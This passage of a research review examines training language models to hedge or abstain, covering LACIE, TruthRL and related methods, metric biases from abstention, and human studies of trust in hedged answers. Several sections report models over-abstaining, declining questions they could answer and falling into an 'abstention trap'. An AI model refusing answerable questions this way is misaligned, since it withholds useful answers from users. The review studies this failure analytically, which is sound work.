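Before LACIE training, Mistral-7B had correctly answered 33% of the questions that it declined after training, Llama3-8B 36% and Llama3-70B 47%. The models had correctly answered 62%, 56% and 64%, respectively, of the questions that they still answered after training. They therefore tended to decline harder questions, but they also gave up many right answers.

If an answer has probability p of being right, abstaining is better than answering when

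cost of a wrong answer / value of a right answer > p / (1 − p)

The table applies this to each base model's abstentions as a group, per 1,000 questions.

| Speaker | Questions declined | Right answers given up | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 253 | 84 | 169 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-8B | 354 | 126 | 228 | 0.55 |
| Llama3-70B | 328 | 154 | 174 | 0.88 |

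For Mistral-7B, abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. If it had declined 253 questions at random, it would have given up 138 right answers to avoid 115 wrong ones. For Llama3-70B, abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.9 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The break-evens for the Llama models are lower bounds, because the calculation counts the untrained models' non-answers as wrong. If those non-answers were spread evenly over the questions, the break-evens would be about 0.7 for Llama3-8B and 1.2 for Llama3-70B.

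LACIE looks worse when compared with correctness training. Per 1,000 questions, the Llama3-70B base model gave about 680 right and 200 wrong answers after correctness training, and about 460 right and 210 wrong after LACIE. Its extra abstentions removed about 220 right answers without reducing the number of errors. For Mistral-7B, LACIE gave 110 fewer right answers and 54 fewer wrong ones. These counts ignore how doubtful the remaining errors sound, but they suggest that LACIE's abstentions are a side effect that loses more right answers than it prevents wrong ones.

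### How abstention distorts the measures

ECE leaves out abstentions, so declining questions can change it a lot. Suppose a speaker answers 100 questions in the same tone, and the listener gives each answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. The speaker gets 35 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones, so accuracy is 0.5 and ECE is 0.2. If the speaker declines all the hard questions, ECE falls to 0, even though the speaker words the remaining answers the same way and the listener is just as confident in them.

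Stengel-Eskin and colleagues mention excluding abstentions only for ECE. If they count abstentions as wrong answers when computing AUROC, the score will rise whenever the listener responds to "I don't know" with low confidence. If the listener ranked every abstention below every right answer, Mistral-7B's AUROC of 0.74 would correspond to only 0.52 on the questions it answered. The actual figure for answered questions is probably higher, since 69% of the answers the listener accepted were right, compared with 60% of all the answers given. Publishing AUROC for the answered questions alone would show whether abstentions raised the reported score.

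Recall and overall accuracy have the opposite bias, because they give no credit for avoiding a mistake. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that any single score over all questions assigns a value to abstention. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the error rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus the error rate counts it as halfway between the two.

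They recommend reporting both *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. For the Mistral-7B base model, LACIE reduced coverage to 75% but lowered risk only from 41% to 40%, a small improvement for declining a quarter of the questions. The untrained model had got 62% of the questions that the trained model answered right, so the trained model seems to have done slightly worse on them.

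### Truthfulness on TruthfulQA

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 wrongly warned of arthritis. Judge models scored each of Mistral-7B's replies for truthfulness and informativeness.

| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
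|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Trained with LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

A reply counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. It would score poorly on informativeness, which is measured separately. In the original tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its replies were both truthful and informative.

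Most of LACIE's gain in truthfulness came from informative replies. Only 10% of its replies were uninformative. Even if all of these were non-answers that counted as truthful, 45% of replies were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 27% before training. Non-answers can therefore account for at most 10 of the 28 points gained, or about a third.

Hedging, rather than greater knowledge, probably explains much of the other 18 points of the gain, since LACIE hardly changed Mistral-7B's accuracy on the trivia questions it answered. Expressing uncertainty also counts as truthful, so "I'm not sure, but you might get arthritis" could pass as both truthful and informative.

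The estimate also depends on the judges. Lin and colleagues found that their automated judges often marked qualified answers as false and tended to mark long replies as informative. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used newer open judges that they describe as comparable. If these make the same mistakes, the truthfulness score may be too low for qualified answers, and some long replies that don't answer the question may have counted as informative.

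### Probabilities instead of silence

Band and colleagues consider abstaining second best, because it gives the user no plausible answers and no indication of how likely each one is. Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, and a doctor can test for them one at a time. If the speaker gives accurate probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% for the conditions, a doctor who tests in that order needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55 tests on average to find the right one. If the speaker says only that it doesn't know, a doctor with no other information needs 2 on average.

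The reward strongly discourages abstaining, because naming even one unlikely candidate scores higher. An abstention gets the same −9.2 as any text that omits the true answer, and loses another 5 because the listener's probabilities add up to 0 instead of 1.

Whether a doubtful answer is better for people than no answer depends on how they respond to it. Suppose Mistral-7B had answered the 253 questions it declined, and people had relied on its answers as often as they did in Wang and Hu's comparison. If the answers had expressed weak confidence (9% reliance), people would have accepted about 15 wrong answers and 8 right ones. If they had expressed moderate confidence (54%), people would have accepted about 91 wrong and 45 right. A clearly doubtful answer therefore carries little more risk than no answer and gives the user something to check, but a mildly hedged answer is much more dangerous.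 Declining to answer is also safer when software acts on the answer and no one reads the hedge.

### Rewarding abstention directly

A builder who wants the speaker to abstain can reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the speaker should answer only when p is above 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) observes. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t), as in Tan and colleagues' crowd of users, moves the cutoff to t. A 90% cutoff, for example, requires a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the cutoff and penalty in the question itself.

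During training, *TruthRL* samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above zero, which is the reward for abstaining, so abstentions become less likely.

For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four question sets, this reduced wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% of all replies. Right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Rewarding correctness alone raised right answers to 36.7% but eliminated abstention, so the other 63.3% of replies were wrong.

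*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards abstaining more generously, giving 1 for a right answer or an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A speaker could earn the maximum by never answering, but Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions, mostly where it would have been wrong. The paper's explanation is that the model's behaviour changes less if it keeps its confident right answers than if it declines every question.

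Other models do stop answering. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The speaker then learns to abstain before it has had a chance to find right answers.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a speaker that almost always abstains has trouble learning to answer. The reward is 1 for success, c for abstaining and 0 for an error, so the speaker should answer when its chance of success is above c. But if it already abstains 99.9% of the time, only 0.1% of its replies are attempts that training can compare with abstaining, and the training update shrinks in proportion. In a maze game where the safe option was to walk to a nearby square, ordinary training with c at 0.3 or above soon made the player always choose that square, while with c at 0.1 the player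 stopped choosing it.

Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity for each question:

(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so the objective always pushes the speaker to keep trying, which leads to some extra guessing. Suppose a speaker would succeed 40% of the time if it tried, and c is 0.8. The ordinary reward is highest if it never tries, while the new objective is highest if it tries a third of the time. On questions where none of the sampled attempts succeeds, only the second term has any effect, and it favours abstaining.

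Arora and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at five values of c, each paired with its own instruction, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of replies and lowered success by only 3.1 percentage points. The model gave up about one right answer for every 23 wrong ones it avoided, while Mistral-7B trained with LACIE gave up one for every two. But abstaining was much easier to get right on AIME, because the Qwen3 model failed about four-fifths of the problems when it always tried.

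The caution partly carried over to unanswerable questions on other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model had an F1 score of 0.677 at its most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified.

### Leaving the decision outside the speaker

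Damani and colleagues train a model to state its confidence, so that software can hide any answer below a chosen threshold. Arora and colleagues compared this method on mathematics with their own, which trains the model to abstain, and theirs had higher success at the same error rate. However, the confidence threshold can be changed at any time, while a model trained to abstain offers only the levels of caution it has learned.

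Researchers dispute how well a builder can control those levels. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the balance between accuracy and errors. Zhang and colleagues found much less control when they retrained three models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In theory, raising the reward across that range should move the cutoff from 25% to 75%, but coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

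Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training to abstain makes a speaker better at choosing which questions to decline. On average, 84% of the questions that the *TruthRL* models declined were ones the original model had got wrong. Hiding the original model's answers when repeated samples disagreed in meaning did just as well, at 85%. The corresponding figures for LACIE's base models are lower, at 67%, 64% and 53%. However, two of Zhang and colleagues' three question sets were harder, so a larger share of any abstentions would have been justified.

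The *TruthRL* models still made fewer errors at the same coverage, because training had also improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and fitted a small classifier to their internal activations to predict which answers were wrong. At the same coverage, this approach had lower risk than *TruthRL* in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. This advantage was small, but the threshold for withholding an answer remained adjustable.

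A system with an external threshold also doesn't have to treat every "I don't know" as a reliable sign of ignorance. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. Without that option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had declined. With an external threshold, the model still produces an answer when the software hides it, so the system can show that answer and its estimated probability to users who would rather have a doubtful lead than nothing.

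## Testing on people whether trust follows correctness

A listener-aware speaker succeeds if people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Simulated listeners can only predict whether people will. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues and Band and colleagues both tested this on human readers, but gave them very different tasks.

### Judging a teammate's answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose 100 TriviaQA questions. The Mistral-7B base model, without LACIE training, had answered half of them correctly. Each question appeared once with that model's reply and once with the LACIE-trained model's. They recruited experienced workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and admitted only those who gave the expected responses to four practice items. All five participants passed the attention checks mixed in with the questions.

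The instructions described a trivia game in which a teammate supplies the answers. Participants accepted or rejected each answer without looking anything up, and said whether they already knew the right one. The table leaves out questions whose answers they said they already knew. Its percentages and counts of rejected wrong answers were calculated from the published figures.

| | Untrained | Trained with LACIE |
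|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Share of right answers accepted | 84% | 81% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 76% | 41% |
| Share of all judgements that were correct | 52% | 69% |

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report the drop from 32 to 17 as a 47% reduction in false acceptances. With the untrained model, people accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so their trust hardly depended on correctness. With the trained model, the difference was 40 points. Treating acceptance and rejection as two levels of confidence gives an AUROC of 0.54 before training and 0.70 after, close to the 0.54 and 0.74 with the simulated listener on the full test set.

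The game's scores show how much the models' wording helped participants. They gained a point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost a point for accepting a wrong one, and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. They scored 6 points with the untrained model and 33.5 with the trained one. Rejecting every answer would have scored 23.5 and 22.5 respectively, so participants would have done better to ignore the untrained model, but they benefited from listening to the trained one.

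### How far the result reaches

The size of the improvement is uncertain. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accepted wrong answers would run from about 15 to 55 percentage points. The interval for the change in accepted right answers would run from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 15. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that people, unlike the simulated listener, do not become less likely to accept right answers, but 37 right answers per model are too few to establish that.

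The judgements were not independent either, because five people made all of them. Only one person judged each reply, and different people judged the two replies to a question. A trusting participant who happened to see more of the untrained model's replies would have widened the gap. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also shuffled the replies before dividing them into batches, so participants probably saw both models' replies as coming from one teammate. A hedge may stand out more among the untrained model's confident errors than among replies that all come from a speaker that often hedges.

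Abstentions could change the interpretation more than any of this. If a participant saw "I don't know" and rejected it, the reply probably counted as a wrong answer correctly rejected. The trained model abstained on about a quarter of the full test set. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 replies in the table would be abstentions. If 20 of the 24 rejected replies were abstentions, people accepted 17 of the 21 wrong answers the model gave, or 81%, which is no better than before training. With 10 abstentions, the figure would be 55%. The real number may be small, since Stengel-Eskin and colleagues mention only "several" abstentions in a hand-labelled sample of 100 replies. An abstention and a rejected wrong answer both spare the user a false belief, but only a hedged answer tests whether people notice doubt.

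The instructions may have made participants more responsive to hedges. Participants read that accepting a wrong answer was the worse error and that they should reject any answer less than 50% likely to be right. The scoring rule made a slightly stricter cutoff optimal, at 2 / (2 + 1.5), or 57%. Pay depended on the quality of the work, not the score, so a wrong decision did not reduce it. The instructions were the same for both models, so they alone cannot explain the difference between the models. However, people in a hurry for an answer might overlook the same hedges.

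The rates are also hard to apply elsewhere because of how the questions were selected. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took 20 examples from each of five ranges of the simulated listener's confidence, so very doubtful and very confident replies were probably more common than in ordinary use. They tested one 7-billion-parameter base model on trivia and did not test the chat version of Llama3-70B, for which a simple prompt had worked about as well as LACIE.

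People also didn't judge replies from the model trained on correctness alone. With the simulated listener, that training had a much smaller effect on Mistral-7B than LACIE did, so it probably wouldn't account for most of the human result. But the experiment with people compares LACIE only with no training, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from rewarding the listener's response.

### Reading a stated probability

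Band and colleagues had people read paragraphs that three versions of Llama 2 7B wrote about 1,008 TriviaQA questions. They started with 117 workers, gave an hour-long test to the 32 who passed a first example, and hired the best 15. The workers saw each question with its correct answer and a paragraph, then recorded the probability that the paragraph gave to its leading answer and whether that answer was right.

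| Speaker | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.374–0.434 |
| Summary distillation only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.135–0.192 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.091–0.145 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The second training stage probably improved calibration for human readers, though perhaps only slightly, since the last two intervals overlap a little.

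This experiment shows that people can extract the probabilities, but not that they would act on them. The instructions told workers to interpret the text literally and gave examples with explicit percentages. Someone who follows those instructions will write down 60% for "I'm 60% sure" even if the rest of the paragraph has convinced them the answer is right. The workers also had the correct answer in front of them, so their responses didn't depend on how much they trusted the paragraph.

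For the fully trained speaker, two workers' confidence readings correlated at 0.89, while people's readings correlated at 0.63 with those of Claude, the simulated listener. Claude can therefore give nearly the same overall ECE as people while reading many individual paragraphs differently. On whether the leading answer was correct, people and Claude had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These figures may overstate Claude's agreement with people, because Band and colleagues discarded the work of five people whose agreement with Claude fell below a kappa of 0.40. That may have removed careless workers, but it would also have removed careful ones who read hedges differently from Claude.

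### Forming confidence from an explanation

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues come closer to ordinary use, since participants decided for themselves how much to believe a model. Each person judged 40 answers, chosen evenly across the model's levels of internal confidence. The default explanations were shown to 122 people, and another 179 saw versions that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The last column covers only the versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

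| Model | Internal confidence | People, default wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

Matching the wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUROC between people and the models. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs between the three kinds of wording using the same ratings they used to score the result. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, both still better than with the default wording.

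How well a speaker recognises its own errors limits how well people can judge which of its answers to trust. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence signals typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. LACIE's human result of 0.70 is at the bottom of that range. If people reach the same AUROC as the speaker's internal confidence, better wording can add little, and the builder would have to improve the speaker's ability to recognise its own errors.

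Knowing that an answer is doubtful also helps people only if they can act on it. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but they had no better answers of their own, and their accuracy did not improve.

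### Hedges that prompt people to check

In a preregistered experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw a response from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the response was right.

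| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | not asked | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 9 percentage points even though the AI hedged at random. In that group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged responses and 23% of the unhedged ones. An exploratory analysis attributed the higher accuracy to people following fewer of the AI's wrong answers. In a game like LACIE's, where people can't look anything up, random hedges should lead them to reject right and wrong answers alike. When people can check, a speaker may help them just by sounding less sure, so higher accuracy does not show that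 the speaker hedges on the answers more likely to be wrong.

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to accuracy and agreement compared with no hedges. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, which weakens the case for preferring first-person hedges. People were also less willing to use the system again when it used first-person hedges than when it used the other kind.

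Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They never relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The published percentages are all multiples of 4, as they would be if 25 people had judged each phrase. If so, each figure has a margin of error of up to 20 points, and the ranking of phrases with similar percentages is unreliable.

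### The same speaker in another language

Rathi and colleagues tested whether reliance on confident wording differs between languages. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, along with the opening words of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They defined overreliance risk as how often people relied on strongly worded answers, multiplied by the share of such answers that were wrong in a separate test of the models.

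| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The product is accurate only if people rely equally on right and wrong answers with the same wording. That was true by design here, because participants never saw the answers, but real readers might rely less on an implausible one. The risk applies only to strongly worded answers. When prompted to express its confidence in Japanese, GPT-4o used weak wording 59% of the time, so Japanese readers would see fewer of the answers that carry the 12% risk. Comparing total harm between languages would require multiplying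 each wording's risk by how often the model uses it.

A model trained on the responses of English listeners may not suit Japanese readers. The same people relied more on every kind of confidence marker in Japanese than in English, so a phrase that makes readers cautious enough in English may be too weak when translated into Japanese.

### Designing a larger test

These experiments suggest how a builder could test a listener-trained speaker properly. The builder would randomly assign people to one of four speakers, so that each participant gets used to one speaker's habits:

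- the untrained speaker
- a speaker trained on correctness alone
- the listener-trained speaker
- the listener-trained speaker with its expressions of confidence shuffled among its answers.

The second group shows how much of the benefit comes from rewarding the listener's response. The fourth group hears as many hedges as the third, but they are placed at random, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If the fourth group does as well as the third, the speaker has only made people more cautious. A fifth group could see the untrained speaker's answers with a percentage attached, which may be a simpler way to get the same result.

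Before seeing the reply, participants should say whether they know the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked afterwards, when a convincing reply may have persuaded some people that they had already known it. Each participant would then use the answer, discard it, or pay a small part of their winnings to look it up, and would also estimate the probability that it is right. The study should record both the choice and the estimate because people in the drone-alert experiment made better decisions without reporting the facts more accurately. Pay should depend on the decisions, with the penalty for each error set to match the intended use.

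The questions should range from easy to hard. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so a test with only hard questions would miss correct answers that sound too doubtful. The test should also include long arguments as well as short trivia answers, because preference training can make long arguments more convincing without making them more correct.

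For each speaker, the builder should report how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, with abstentions counted separately. Combining these into one accuracy figure would hide the fact that a speaker gets people to reject everything. The builder should also report the number of each outcome per 100 questions asked, so that a speaker doesn't appear to improve just by declining hard questions.

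To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent judgements of wrong answers:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between judgements by the same person is ρ, the builder must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes 20 wrong answers per person.

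| Acceptance of wrong answers | Independent judgements per group | People per group, ρ = 0.1 | People per group, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% against 41% | 30 | 5 | 8 |
| 61% against 41% | 97 | 15 | 24 |
| 51% against 41% | 388 | 57 | 94 |

Detecting a difference as large as LACIE's takes few people in theory, but with only five per group, one unusually trusting person could distort the result, so 20 per group would be a sensible minimum. The comparison with correctness training needs more people because the difference may be much smaller. A pilot study can estimate ρ. The questions should come from a pool of several hundred, and the analysis should account for differences between questions as well as between people, as Kim and colleagues did.

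Showing that people still accept right answers requires a separate sample-size calculation. To rule out a drop of 10 percentage points from an acceptance rate of about 83%, each group needs about 175 independent judgements of right answers. If each person judges 20 right answers and ρ is 0.1, that requires 26 people per group. The LACIE study had 37 judgements of right answers for each model.

With 57 people in each of four groups, the test needs 228 participants. Each would see about 50 answers, leaving roughly 40 after removing those they already know. At the pace Stengel-Eskin and colleagues estimated, this would take about 20 minutes and cost $5 per person at $15 an hour. Kim and colleagues excluded 38% of their responses, mostly to guard against bots and careless answers. At a similar exclusion rate, the test would require recruiting about 370 people and cost about $1,900 before platform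 fees, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

To see how trust changes with experience, the builder could invite the same people back for several sessions and reveal the right answers after each one. In the shopping experiment on hindsight training, people's ratings of the two chatbots diverged only after they had learned how their purchases turned out. People may come to distrust all of an untrained speaker's answers, including the right ones. They may learn that a listener-trained speaker's hedges are reliable, or they may stop noticing them. Comparing the gap between the two acceptance rates in the first and last sessions would distinguish these outcomes.

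Conversations need a similar test, because a listener's view of the speaker can change from one message to the next. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people predict a chatbot's behaviour, talk to it, and then assess how it had behaved. A test of a listener-aware speaker could likewise ask people, before and after a conversation, how often they expect the speaker's answers to be right.

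At the end of the experiment, participants should choose whether to keep the speaker for another paid round. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, so a builder would want to know whether users would abandon a well-calibrated speaker for one that sounds more confident.
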